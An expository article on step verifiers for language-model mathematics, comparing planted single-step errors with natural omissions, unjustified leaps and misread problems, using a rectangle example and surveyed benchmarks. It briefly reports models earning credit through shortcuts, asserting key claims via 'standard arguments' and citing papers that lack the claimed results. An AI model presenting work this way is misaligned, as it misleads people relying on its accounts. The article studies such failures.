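# Whether single-step edits can represent omissions, unjustified leaps and misread problems in mathematical reasoning

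## Step verifiers, planted errors and four kinds of failure

Large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, solve mathematics problems by writing out their reasoning line by line. Some of that reasoning is wrong, sometimes even when the final answer is right. To catch these errors, researchers build step verifiers, which are models that judge each step of a solution separately. Researchers use these judgements to choose among candidate solutions, to stop a model that has gone wrong partway through a solution, and to reward sound reasoning during training.

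Researchers need examples of mistakes to train verifiers, and mistakes in known places to test them. An easy way to get these is to plant errors. A person or another model takes a correct solution and deliberately introduces a mistake, usually by rewriting one step. A wrong multiplication is easy to plant this way. It is much less clear that rewriting one step can reproduce a missing justification, an unchecked assumption, a forgotten condition or an answer to the wrong question. Models make all these kinds of mistakes when trying to solve a problem (natural errors, as opposed to planted ones), and a verifier trained only on planted slips may not recognise them.

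A small problem makes the difference concrete. A rectangle has integer sides, perimeter 20, and is not a square. What is its largest possible area? Call the sides a and b. A full solution takes five steps:

1. Half the perimeter is 10, so a + b = 10.
2. The area is a(10 − a), which equals 25 − (a − 5)².
3. The area therefore falls as a moves away from 5 in either direction.
4. The problem rules out a = 5, which gives a square, so a is 4 or 6.
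5. The area is 4 × 6 = 24.

### Steps, and why anyone checks them

A step is one unit of a solution, usually a sentence or a short paragraph, that the verifier judges on its own. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained the model that wrote their solutions to put each step on a new line. For *ProcessBench*, a test set of 3,400 solutions in which experts marked the earliest error, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a language model redraw the breaks, because some models had started a new line after every fragment while others had packed several inferences into one paragraph. The placement of the breaks matters because if steps 2 to 4 above formed a single step, a fault in any of them would count against all three.

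Checking only the final answer takes far less work than checking every step, but it misses many faulty solutions. Among solutions with correct final answers, experts working for Zheng and colleagues found a faulty step in 3.5% of those to grade-school problems, and in 32.2% and 51.8% of those to two sets of olympiad-level problems. Those solutions came from open models that are now old, but newer models show a similar pattern. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, examined current frontier models on hard science and mathematics questions. They judged that between 8.2% and 44.1% of the answers that earned credit, depending on the model, rested on a shortcut such as guessing or an unfinished search. They treat these figures as lower bounds because their automatic judge caught only about 61% of the cases that human experts had confirmed. However, their standard can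 also count a sound solution as a shortcut. They include a model that found six consecutive primes with a given product by numerical search, because the problem was meant to test number theory, even though multiplying the primes confirms the result.

An answer check also doesn't work for proofs, which have no final answer to compare, and when it rejects a solution, it doesn't show where the reasoning first went wrong.

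### Process reward models and critics

Step verifiers come in two forms. The first, a process reward model, scores each step. Lightman and colleagues' model reads the whole solution once and, at the end of every step, outputs the probability that the step is correct. The solution's score is the product of these probabilities. A solution with four steps at 0.95 and one at 0.10 scores about 0.08, so a single suspect step is enough to give the whole solution a low score. When used to pick one solution out of many, the model found a correct answer to 78.2% of a set of competition problems and clearly beat a model trained on final answers alone.

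A critic is a language model that writes out its assessment before it gives a verdict. It needs no special training. Zheng and colleagues gave general-purpose models a solution with numbered paragraphs and asked for the number of the first faulty one, or −1 if there was none. The best critics did better than any process reward model in the comparison, which the researchers attributed to critics being able to reason before giving a verdict.

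The names no longer separate the two clearly. In *GPRM*, Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) describe a "process reward model" that behaves like a critic, writing a four-part analysis of each step before labelling it correct or incorrect. It also has access to the later steps, which many verifiers do not. One of the prompts in *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), a study of physics solutions, hides everything after the step under review, so a verifier cannot check whether a missing argument comes later.

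### Measuring a verifier

Error recall is the share of faulty steps that a verifier marks as faulty. Recall on sound steps is the share of sound steps that it marks as sound. Neither means much alone, since a verifier that rejects every step has perfect error recall.

*SPC* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested several verifiers on long solutions by reasoning models. One process reward model caught 98.8% of the faulty steps but accepted only 7.7% of the sound ones. Another, trained on human labels, had the opposite bias, accepting 90.1% of the sound steps but catching only 26.8% of the faulty ones. A plain average of the two recalls hides this imbalance, giving 53.3% for the first model and 58.5% for the second. Researchers therefore often report the harmonic mean, 2xy/(x + y), which is low if either recall is low. Here it gives 14.3% and 41.3%. Both models were much more balanced on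 shorter solutions of an older type, so the bias depends on the solutions being checked as well as on the verifier.

Published "F1" scores are usually this harmonic mean, but papers differ in what they count. Zheng and colleagues count whole solutions, and a verifier gets credit for a faulty one only if it identifies the earliest faulty step. On that measure, the best critic they tested, OpenAI's o1-mini, scored 87.9 and the best process reward model 56.5. A later process reward model scored 78.3, but only 37.3 on the same task when Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, gave it olympiad solutions by the strongest models of the time. GPT-5, used as a critic, scored 69.7 on those solutions. The weaker verifiers had very low error recall because they marked nearly every step as correct.

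### Why researchers plant errors

All of these measurements, and most of the training, depend on knowing which steps are faulty. The obvious way to find out is to ask people. Lightman and colleagues collected about 800,000 human labels on 75,000 solutions, and many later verifiers were trained on this data set, known as PRM800K. Labelling takes much more effort as problems get harder. Pandit and colleagues needed over 500 hours of expert work for 1,860 steps, or more than 15 minutes each. Experts also disagree. Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30% of their solutions because no three of the five annotators agreed on a verdict. Chen and colleagues point out that labels also go out of date, because new models make different mistakes from old ones.

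Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, found a way to do without annotators on problems with a known answer. A model starts from a given step and finishes the solution several times, eight in their case. The continuation success rate is the share of these attempts that end in the correct answer:

continuation success rate = correct final answers ÷ number of attempts

If six of eight attempts from step 3 of the rectangle solution end in 24, the rate is 0.75. A verifier can learn from this rate (a soft label) or from a yes-or-no label that counts the step as good if at least one attempt succeeds (a hard label).

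The weakness is that the rate measures the chance of reaching the right answer from a step, which depends on the model as well as the step. A strong model may recover from a false step, and a weak one may fail after a correct step. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) compared the sources of labels directly in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. A process reward model trained on 860,000 samples labelled by continuation scored 40.1 at locating errors in the ProcessBench solutions, while one trained on 264,000 samples with human labels scored 56.5.

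Planting errors removes the need for annotators and for guesswork about where a fault lies. Someone takes a correct solution, rewrites one step so that it is wrong, and labels that step faulty. In the rectangle solution, step 5 might become "the area is 4 × 6 = 26". Whoever made the change knows where the error is and what kind it is, and can make as many more as needed. Planting also makes critiques easier to grade. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), which describes the code critic CriticGPT, explains that the people who inserted the bugs could easily tell whether a critique had caught them.

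The method is widely used for both testing and training. *PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) offers 6,216 test problems with 83,456 step labels, too many for experts to annotate at the Hard2Verify rate. The method was still in use for training in late 2026, when GPRM started with correct solutions from a public collection, planted errors of chosen types in them, and had a stronger model write analyses for its own model to imitate.

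A single-step edit leaves the steps after the planted error unchanged. If step 1 is changed to a + b = 20, as if the solver had forgotten to halve the perimeter, step 2 still gives the area as a(10 − a). The two steps no longer fit, and a verifier could detect the mismatch without identifying the mistake. A model that had made this mistake itself would have carried it forward, written a(20 − a), and arrived at 9 × 11 = 99. Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, imitate this in formal logic puzzles by recomputing every later step from the planted error. They also use a symbolic prover to confirm that most kinds of planted step do not follow from the steps before them.

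Recomputing makes a planted error more realistic, but the error still begins at a specific bad step. Pandit and colleagues chose not to plant errors in their own test set, partly because they thought injected errors might not represent the ones models make on their own.

### The rectangle, done wrong in four ways

A reader can see that "4 × 6 = 26" is false without reading any other line of the solution, and correcting that one step repairs the whole solution. Each of the following versions goes wrong in a different way.

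- Version A, skipped justification: "a + b = 10. The square, with a = 5, is not allowed. So the largest area is 24."
- Version B, unverified assumption: "a + b = 10. For a = 1, 2, 3 and 4 the areas are 9, 16, 21 and 24. The next case, a = 5, is a square. So the largest area is 24."
- Version C, dropped condition: "a + b = 10. The area is 25 − (a − 5)², which is largest at a = 5. So the largest area is 25."
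- Version D, wrong question: "The area is 20, so ab = 20. The possible sides are 1 and 20, 2 and 10, or 4 and 5, with perimeters 42, 24 and 18. So the smallest perimeter is 18."

Version A contains no false statement. It omits steps 2 and 3 of the full solution, so the last sentence has become an unjustified leap. Its conclusion may well be true, but nothing on the page supports it. Whether this counts as an error depends on the grader. A teacher who only wanted the number would accept it, but Zheng and colleagues told their annotators to count missing justifications that affect a solution's validity, and Pandit and colleagues gave no credit for "X follows from Y" where Y lacked support.

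Version B looks more careful, and every area in it is right. But the writer stops at a = 5 and assumes that none of the cases from 6 to 9 gives a larger area. The assumption is true, because swapping the sides turns each of those cases into a rectangle already on the list, and one sentence saying so would complete the argument. Ren and colleagues found the same shortcut in the work of frontier models, where a search ends at the first suitable candidate without showing that it covered every case. They also found decisive results asserted without support, as in version A. They warn that such solutions can pass a step-by-step check, since each step may be fine on its own.

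In version C the algebra is sound, and 25 is the largest area of a rectangle with perimeter 20. The only error is that the solution never mentions or applies the problem's condition "not a square". A verifier has to keep going back to the problem statement to catch this.

Version D misreads the problem. The step "the area is 20" is false, but everything after it is correct work on a different task, and correcting that sentence would leave nothing worth keeping. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) instructs its reviewing model to quote the faulty text when the error is in a particular step, and to give the location as "whole solution" when the solution answers another question.

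Checking final answers against the known one rules out C, D and the planted slip, which end in 25, 18 and 26. Versions A and B pass because both end in 24. The continuation success rate doesn't expose them either, because a model continuing from the last sentence of version A only has to repeat the number already given, and all eight attempts would probably succeed.

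## What replacing one step can and cannot express

Whether someone could produce versions A to D by planting a single error depends on what counts as changing one step. Write a solution as a problem Q followed by steps s₁, s₂, …, sₙ. A single-step edit picks one position k and puts a new step sₖ′ there:

before: Q, s₁, …, sₖ₋₁, sₖ, sₖ₊₁, …, sₙ

after: Q, s₁, …, sₖ₋₁, sₖ′, sₖ₊₁, …, sₙ

A single-step edit replaces one step of a correct solution and leaves the problem, the number of steps and the wording of every other step unchanged. The definition excludes deleting a step, rewriting two steps, or replacing one and letting a model write a new ending. Because the starting solution is correct, any fault in the result comes from the replacement.

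### Truth, completeness and fit

A solution can go wrong in its individual statements, in the inferences between them, or in the question it tries to answer. These three categories are a working division, not a published taxonomy, though the second has a published definition.

Truth belongs to a single step, and it is what the slip 4 × 6 = 26 lacks.

Completeness is a property of the move from one step to the next. *Mind the Gap* (2025), a study of missing steps in the worked solutions that researchers use to train language models, defines a function V on pairs of neighbouring steps. V(sₖ, sₖ₊₁) is True if the move is detailed enough and logically sound, and False if the writer has skipped something necessary. The problem counts as s₀, so the first pair is the problem and the opening step. Wherever V is False, some sequence of missing steps could be inserted between sₖ and sₖ₊₁ so that V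 is True for every neighbouring pair from sₖ to sₖ₊₁.

Suppose we remove steps 2 and 3 from the rectangle solution. Step 1 (a + b = 10) then comes right before step 4, which concludes that a is 4 or 6. Step 1 alone doesn't justify that conclusion, so V(s₁, s₄) is False. Steps 2 and 3 are the missing run, since V(s₁, s₂), V(s₂, s₃) and V(s₃, s₄) are all True.

V has no formula. To make training examples, the researchers deleted steps from solutions they assumed were complete, and they counted V as False wherever they had deleted a step. Comparing only neighbouring steps is also too narrow for ordinary mathematics, where a step may use something from much earlier. It is more workable to read V as comparing each step with everything before it, including Q.

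Fit belongs to the whole solution. Do the steps together answer Q, or some other problem Q′?

If the earlier steps are true and the next one is false, the move to it must be unsound, because sound reasoning from true statements never leads to a false one. But an unfinished move can still reach a true statement, as version A does with 24. An omission can therefore break completeness while every written sentence stays true, so a verifier that checks only whether each sentence is true will miss leaps even though it catches slips.

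A misreading can pass both tests relative to Q′. Version D is a sound solution to "a rectangle has integer sides and area 20; what is its smallest perimeter?", and only a comparison with the real problem exposes the misreading. Its first sentence is false for Q, but a misreading doesn't need a false sentence. If the full solution ended with "So the sides are 4 and 6" in place of step 5, every sentence would be true of the rectangle in the problem and every move would be complete, but the solution wouldn't give the area the problem asked for.

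Strictly pairwise checking often misses when a solution doesn't fit the problem, because the problem appears only in the first pair. In version C, a + b = 10 follows from the problem, the formula follows from a + b = 10, and 25 follows from the formula, so the check never catches the forgotten condition.

### Building the four versions

The constructions below follow from the definition alone. No experiment stands behind them, but anyone can check them against the five steps.

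Version A lacks steps 2 and 3, and a single-step edit cannot shorten a solution. The closest it can come to deleting a step is replacing it with an empty one, such as "Next, consider the area." Replacing step 3 this way does little harm, because the expression 25 − (a − 5)² in step 2 already shows that the area falls on either side of 5. Replacing step 2 does more harm, because step 3 then begins "The area therefore falls" with nothing before it to support the "therefore". This is an unjustified leap, but a smaller one than in version A, which lacks both the claim about the area and its proof. Reproducing version A takes two empty replacements. It would take only one if the original writer had put steps 2 and 3 in one paragraph, so whether a single-step edit can reproduce version A depends partly on where the step breaks fall.

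One replacement can reproduce version B's unverified assumption in slightly different words. If step 2 becomes "For a = 1, 2, 3 and 4 the areas are 9, 16, 21 and 24," then step 3 states that the area decreases on both sides of a = 5 with evidence from only one side. If the original solution had listed all eight allowed values of a, cutting the list off after 4 would match version B exactly.

Version C requires changing steps 4 and 5 together, because changing only one makes them contradict each other. If only step 4 changes, to "The area is largest at a = 5", step 5 still gives the area as 4 × 6 = 24. If only step 5 changes, to "The area is 5 × 5 = 25", step 4 still rules out a = 5. A verifier can spot either contradiction without looking at the problem, which defeats the purpose of planting a dropped condition.

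Version D keeps none of the five steps. Changing only step 1, to "The area is 20, so ab = 20", creates an immediate conflict with step 2, which still gives the area as a(10 − a), a formula that comes from the perimeter.

| Failure | What fails | Changes needed to the five steps | Result of replacing only one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip: 4 × 6 = 26 | Truth | Step 5 | The slip itself |
| A, skipped justification | Completeness | Remove steps 2 and 3 | A smaller gap, if the new step 2 is empty |
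| B, unverified assumption | Completeness | Put the short list in place of steps 2 and 3 | Nearly the same failure, or exactly the same if the original listed every case |
| C, dropped condition | Fit: answers the problem without "not a square" | Steps 4 and 5 | Neighbouring steps that contradict each other |
| D, wrong question | Fit: answers a problem about area 20 | All five steps | A first step that clashes with the second |
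| Wrong quantity: "the sides are 4 and 6" | Fit: answers a question about sides | Step 5 | The failure itself |

The rows differ in how many other steps use the changed material. A replacement fits in if the later steps can still build on it and the earlier steps do not contradict it. A question misread only in its final words can meet both conditions, but a problem misread from the first line cannot. *Masked Thought* (2024), a study of a training method, uses a 2022 classification that similarly sorts errors by the work needed to repair them. In that classification, a single missing step is a minor error because adding one step repairs it, while a misunderstood question needs substantial rewriting.

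### The case that one step is enough

Single-step edits can do more than the table suggests. For example, step 2 could be replaced with "For a fixed perimeter, the area shrinks as a rectangle gets further from a square." Steps 3 to 5 follow from this and every sentence is true, but the fact on which the whole solution depends now has no proof. No verifier could detect this unjustified leap by looking for inconsistencies between steps. Single-step edits can therefore represent a missing justification, provided that whoever plants the error writes a plausible claim without support. An instruction to make the step false steers them away from doing so.

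Misreadings can also have a definite starting point. For *Stepwise Verification and Remediation of Student Reasoning Errors* (2024), teachers marked the first wrong step in 1,002 incorrect solutions to school word problems and categorized each error, with misunderstanding the question as one of the categories. If a teacher can identify the step where a misreading begins, someone can write such a step into a correct solution. To create training data, *ProJudge* (2025) asked GPT-4o to insert errors into correct solutions and mark each step as right or wrong. The available error types included "question understanding error", but *ProJudge* requested several errors per solution, so the results were not single-step edits.

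An edit in the middle of a solution still clashes with later steps, because it affects both the inference into the new step and the inference out of it. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math reasoning with LLMs* (2025) separates native errors, which are faults inside a step, from accumulation errors, which are valid steps that rest on a wrong premise. The solver who forgot to halve the perimeter and arrived at 99 made one native error and several accumulation errors. An edited solution has only the native error. Its later steps are still true, but they no longer follow from the text before them.

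This makes no difference for some verifiers. The process reward model of Lightman and colleagues scores each step from the text up to that point, and its training labels stop at the first wrong step, so later steps have no effect. Version D then shrinks to the problem followed by "The area is 20, so ab = 20", with the label "wrong", which a single replacement can produce. Version C shrinks to steps 1 to 3 followed by "The largest area is therefore 25, at a = 5", and the contradiction with step 5 disappears. A critic that receives the whole solution can still find the contradiction. The limits in the table therefore apply mainly to verifiers that use later steps to judge earlier ones, and to test sets that give verifiers complete solutions.

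An omission has no sentence of its own, but a grader can mark it at the first step that relies on the missing material. Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *LeanPRM*, did this on a large scale. They had a model write proofs in which every sentence of ordinary mathematics came with matching code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. They labelled the first sentence whose code failed, and every sentence after it, "incorrect". A second model sorted the failures into types, including "unjustified assumption", for a claim the preceding steps don't support, and "missing case or side condition", for something required that the proof leaves out. This produced 10,634 proofs with a label on every step, including proofs whose only fault was a gap.

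A data set of deliberately introduced errors also treats omission as a fault in one step. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning of Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 turn correct solutions to word problems into 1,800 faulty ones, each meant to contain one type of error in one step. "Missing step" is one of the nine error types. Three people checked 180 of the solutions and found that 92.5% met this specification. However, limiting the error to one step doesn't necessarily mean leaving every other step unchanged.

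### Making a failure and labelling its place

A step can be labeled faulty even if changing it did not create the fault and changing it back would not remove it. If steps 2 and 3 are deleted from the rectangle solution, a grader would mark step 4 as faulty because it concludes too early that a is 4 or 6. Yet step 4 is word for word the same as in the correct solution. The same thing happens in the single-step edit that imitates version B. The new step 2 lists correct products, and the fault lies in step 3, which was not edited. Automatically labeling the edited step as faulty would therefore train a verifier to reject the correct arithmetic in step 2 and accept the unjustified leap in step 3.

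A proof in *LeanPRM* shows how artificial the marked location of an error can be. The task was to show that the sum of several quadratic expressions is zero at two different real numbers. The proof stops after nineteen sound steps, the last of which is "Let S denote the sum of all the aᵢ". The researchers' rule marks the last step of an unfinished argument as incorrect, so the label falls on this definition, which cannot be false and does not rely on anything missing. Four commercial models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol, accepted all nineteen steps. That is reasonable if each step is judged separately, but the theorem remains unproved.

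Even when a gap lies in the middle of a proof, verifiers can place it at different steps. In another example from the same collection, step 5 asserts that a set of numbers contains a certain number of suitable pairs, supported only by a sketch of an induction. Lean failed at step 5, whereas Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol first flagged step 6. Both locations are defensible, since step 5 makes the unsupported claim and step 6 is the first to use it.

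A rule for assigning gaps to steps only helps if someone notices the gap. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* re-examined the Hard2Verify solutions and overturned five verdicts of "valid". Four of these solutions contained a false step. The fifth left out half of the required proof, an upper bound that takes more than a page in the official solution. The original experts had marked every step of it as correct, even though Pandit and colleagues had told them to mark a missed case as an error in the step that states the result. This is one solution out of 200.

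The same study lets its reviewing model locate a missing case in the "whole solution", as it can with a misread problem, or in the final claim that lacks support, so not every gap has to be assigned to a step. The model may report that a solution fails to complete its task only when it is examining the whole solution, because an excerpt from a complete solution will often look incomplete.

Misreadings are easier to locate in principle, because the solution contains a sentence that states them, such as "the area is 20", but models still have trouble finding them. Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, gave six models solutions that teachers had marked and asked for the first wrong step. When the error was a misunderstanding of the question, the models tended to choose a much later step than the teachers had. Their misses on calculation errors showed no such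 tendency. One plausible explanation is that the models noticed the misreading only when it led to something odd. The models date from 2024 and earlier, and the best of them found the right step in only about 55% of cases without a reference solution, so the finding is weak evidence about current models. It does show that a misreading can become visible at a different step from the one where it begins.

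Li and colleagues' results for omissions are consistent with this. The 2023 version of GPT-4 noticed an error in 93.5% of its judgements on solutions with a missing step, but its average accuracy was only 60.8% across four tasks: noticing an error, locating it, naming its type and correcting it. For formulas applied in the wrong situation, the figures were 99.5% and 87.8%.

### Two rules for steps that are true but unsupported

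The labelling rule determines whether an omission counts as an error, and the two best-known human-labelled data sets use different rules. Under the instructions OpenAI published with PRM800K, a step could earn the top rating only if the labeller could confirm it within about half a minute, if necessary with a calculator or a quick look at a standard theorem. If checking the step took pencil and paper, the labeller was to rate it bad for being poorly explained, even if it turned out to be true. *VersaPRM* (2025), which extends process reward models to subjects beyond mathematics, uses nearly the same criterion in its labelling prompt.

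The PRM800K instructions also cover missing cases. In one example, a solution to x² + x = 0 assumes that x is not 0, divides by x and answers −1. The division step is acceptable because it states its assumption and contains no error, but the final answer is bad because the solution never considers x = 0. In a second example, a solution uses the same equation to prove that x must be an integer, and declares the proof finished after finding −1. The conclusion is true because the missed root, 0, is also an integer, but labellers still had to mark the last step as bad.

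For ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues counted a missing justification as an error only if it affected the validity of the solution. Their definition of an error also covers unwarranted assumptions, missing conditions and misunderstandings of the problem, and they encouraged annotators to use their judgement beyond this list. They did not ask annotators to label the type of each error, because they considered the types too hard to separate. The labels therefore don't show how often a missing justification decided the verdict.

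The difference matters most for true steps that lack support. Suppose a solution states the result of a long but routine expansion without showing the work. The step is bad under the PRM800K rule, because a reader needs pencil and paper to confirm it, but can be acceptable under the ProcessBench rule, because the argument remains valid. Version A is less clear-cut. It fails under the PRM800K instructions, which require a final answer to follow clearly from the reasoning. A ProcessBench annotator ought to reject it too, since the missing comparison of areas is the whole substance of the problem. But the annotators had the reference solutions, and one who saw the expected 24 after three true sentences might have accepted it.

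These conventions may affect measured performance. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained one version of a model on their own labels and another on PRM800K. The version trained on their labels did better on four of five test sets but worse on ProcessBench, where it scored 74.9 against 83.0. They suspect that most of this deficit comes from labelling, because a verifier trained on their data learns to flag the first unjustified step whether or not the gap threatens the proof. Over three checkpoints of a longer training run, the number of flags raised before the official error rose from 158 to 236 and then 379. The researchers have not tested this explanation directly, and only the last two checkpoints shared training data. ProcessBench solutions also resemble those in PRM800K, which could account for part of the difference. The researchers' own labels are also imperfect. When another model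 reviewed 30 steps labelled as unjustified assumptions, it judged 13 of them sound. The researchers believe most of these were mislabelled because the Lean code had failed for purely formal reasons.

*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* judges gaps differently depending on the source of the problems. For olympiad solutions, omitting a non-routine argument is grounds for rejection. For research-level solutions, a gap is minor as long as the solution states the claim it needs and gives a coherent route to it, even if a competent reader could not easily supply the missing lemma. V(sₖ, sₖ₊₁) therefore has no fixed value until someone specifies the reader. Replacing a step with nothing can create a serious fault under one standard and an acceptable shortcut under another, while an arithmetic error such as 4 × 6 = 26 is wrong under any standard.

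### Checking the answers given and checking that none is missing

*Grading the Graders* (Yin, 2026) uses two formulas to express a further difficulty that step-by-step checking has with omissions. Let P(x) mean that x satisfies the problem's conditions, and let C be the set of answers the solution proposes.

Correctness: for every c in C, P(c) holds.

Completeness: for every x, if P(x) holds, then x is in C.

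The first formula means that every proposed answer works, and the second means that the solution has proposed every answer that works. Neither implies the other. In one of Yin's examples, a system proposed the value 2 for a problem whose solutions were 0 and 2. Substituting 2 into the conditions confirmed it, but further substitution could not have revealed the 0 because the checker received only the 2. Computing the whole solution set and comparing it with the proposed one revealed the omission. Yin offers this as a point of logic, not as evidence that extra checking improves results. In a trial on 20 problems, the system with its checks solved between 13 and 16, while the same language model without them solved all 20.

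The statement that 24 is the largest possible area combines the same two claims, that some allowed rectangle has area 24 and that no allowed rectangle has a larger area. Version B proves the first claim, but it proves the second only for values of a below 5. Recalculating its products cannot prove the remaining cases.

By the same reasoning, confirming every written step does not show that every necessary step is there. But a step verifier, unlike a substitution checker, can detect the missing cases. Version B ends with the claim that nothing exceeds 24, and a verifier that checks the support for that claim will find four cases where eight are needed. Lean enforces this automatically, since a proof that skips a required case does not compile. The guarantee covers only the theorem as stated in Lean. Yin points out that when a language model also writes the formal statement, it can leave the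 case out there, and the proof will then pass. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues took their theorem statements from existing public collections, so the model writing the proof could not drop a case from the statement.

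## Omissions and unsupported claims in model-written solutions

Researchers began sorting the errors in models' solutions as soon as models started to write out their reasoning. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Wei and colleagues read 50 solutions to grade-school word problems that LaMDA, a Google model, had got wrong. In 8% the only fault was a calculation error, in 16% it was a misplaced number or symbol, and in 22% it was a single missing step. In the other 54% the model had misunderstood the problem or reasoned incoherently. In *Plan-and-Solve Prompting* (2023), Wang, Xu and colleagues gave 100 such problems to a version of GPT-3. It got 46 wrong, 7 through calculation errors, 12 through missing steps and 27 through misunderstanding. When they told the model to plan first and be careful with its variables and calculations, the missing-step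 errors fell to 7 and the misunderstandings stayed at 27.

Both models are many generations old, and both audits covered only wrong answers. In these audits, a "missing step" is an operation the model left out, such as subtracting the apples already eaten. Solutions like versions A and B of the rectangle problem, which reach 24 without justifying it, could not appear in these counts, and finding them requires someone to grade the argument.

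### What failed proofs lack

In a proof problem the argument is the answer, so grading the answer means grading the argument. In *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave ten reasoning models from early 2025 a set of 200 proof problems, ranging from junior high school to university level. The best model proved 59.5% of them, and four models proved 15% or fewer. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged each proof as pass or fail and labeled each failure with one or more error types, chosen from ten specific types and one for anything else. Four types dominated for every model.

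| Error type | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Logical violation | A deduction breaks a rule of logic or algebra | From a < b and c < d, concluding a − c < b − d |
| Hidden assumption | The proof uses a theorem or operation without establishing its conditions | Differentiating a function known only to be continuous |
| Vague argument | Intuition, a picture or the word "obvious" replaces a reason | A series "obviously" converges because its terms shrink |
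| Incomplete proof | An essential part is absent | Proving only one direction of an "if and only if" |

A planted slip imitates only the first type of fault. The other three correspond closely to an unverified assumption, an unjustified leap and an omission. Several of the rarer types are also incomplete arguments, such as a case analysis that omits a case or a general claim based on a few examples.

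A model may leave out an argument that it could have supplied. Guo and colleagues tested this by telling three models to avoid appeals to the obvious and to prove every non-trivial theorem they used. One model's score rose from 24.5% to 28.0%, another's fell from 21.0% to 20.5%, and the third's fell from 37.0% to 32.5%. With one attempt at each of 200 problems, changes of this size could be chance. Still, the instruction produced no clear improvement, though it should have if most of the gaps were arguments the models could have supplied.

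*The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) used human graders on a much larger scale. Thirteen judges, all former participants in the International Mathematical Olympiad or finalists in their countries' selection for it, graded 5,062 proofs by six models. They marked each proof correct or incorrect, explained why, and could attach comments to particular sentences. About 43% of the proofs were correct.

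On the part of the collection made up of recent competition problems with numerical answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 gave the right number about equally often. When the judges also required a valid proof, Gemini's score fell by 8% and o3's by almost 30%. Models with similar answer accuracy can therefore differ greatly in how well they support their answers. Not all of the loss comes from omissions, since a proof can also contain a false step that doesn't affect the result.

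Among more than 1,700 incorrect solutions, Dekoninck and colleagues found 114 in which the model said it could not solve the problem, and o3 wrote 109 of those. Gaps that occur naturally in model-written solutions therefore seldom come with an admission that something is missing.

### A missing lemma in a proof about groups

Jiang, He and colleagues (2025), in *FATE*, had experts grade the ordinary-language reasoning that four models wrote for algebra problems before attempting a formal proof in Lean. On the harder of two sets of 100 problems, the general-purpose model DeepSeek-R1 reasoned correctly on 33%, and three specialised theorem provers on between 3% and 9%. The experts used "gap" for a proof that heads in the right direction but leaves a key, non-trivial step unproved. Often the model has assumed a lemma without stating it, or has cited a theorem so powerful that it makes the argument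 unnecessary.

One of the problems asks for a proof that no group with 396 elements is simple. A group is a collection of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the symmetries of a shape, and a simple group is one that does not break down into smaller groups in a certain way. The usual tools are Sylow's theorems. Since 396 = 4 × 9 × 11, any such group contains subgroups of sizes 4, 9 and 11, and the theorems restrict how many there can be of each. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 assumed that the group was simple and reached a case with 12 subgroups of size 11, 22 of size 9 and 99 of size 4. It then counted their elements, leaving out the identity, which belongs to every subgroup:

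- size 11: 12 × 10 = 120
- size 9: 22 × 8 = 176
- size 4: 99 × 3 = 297

The total is 593, which is more than 396, so the model declared a contradiction.

The arithmetic is right, but the count works only if no two of the subgroups share an element other than the identity. Two different subgroups of size 11 can't, because the size of any overlap must divide 11. But two subgroups of size 9 can share three elements, and two of size 4 can share two. For example, the group of 12 symmetries of a regular hexagon has three subgroups of size 4. Multiplying gives 3 × 3 = 9 non-identity elements, but there are only seven, because all three subgroups contain the half-turn. Jiang and colleagues point out that ruling out such overlaps is a difficult and central part of this proof, which the model's solution omits.

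The theorem is true, and the line "99 × 3 = 297" could appear unchanged in a complete proof that had dealt with the overlaps earlier. As with version A, a single-step edit could introduce this failure only if all the missing material were in one step, which is unlikely for the hardest part of the argument.

### Where the gaps fall

In the group proof, the model wrote out the multiplications and left out the difficult part. In June 2026, referees saw the same pattern in much stronger systems. For *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) collected ten research problems that mathematicians had solved but not published. They tested four systems on these problems: ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three academic programs that call publicly available models many times. One system failed on one problem for technical reasons, which left 39 solutions.

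Two or three specialists refereed each solution without knowing which system had written it. They rated it as essentially flawless, in need of minor revisions, in need of major revisions, or fit only for rejection. Seven of the ten problems received at least one solution in the top two grades, and the referees considered some solutions close to publishable. But the referees repeatedly complained that the systems handled routine parts in meticulous detail and glossed over the most difficult steps, sometimes asserting that a key claim followed from "standard arguments" and sometimes citing papers that did not contain the result.

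Abouzaid and colleagues report this as a theme and give no count, so their report doesn't show what share of the solutions had the fault. It is still the best evidence here about recent systems, because independent specialists graded the work blind. Lack of space is not a convincing explanation for the gaps, because the systems could use up to 12 pages per solution and each problem had a known human proof of at most eight.

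Most steps in a long proof are routine, so an editor who plants an error in a random step will usually pick a routine one. A verifier trained on these edited proofs would learn to look for errors where strong models tend to be careful. The editor could instead choose the crucial step, but would first have to identify it.

The false citations are a separate difficulty because a sentence that names a real paper looks supported, and a verifier given only the solution cannot check whether the paper contains the claim. The academic systems in this trial tried to check their citations, but the referees still found many failures.

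### Unsupported claims that look like background knowledge

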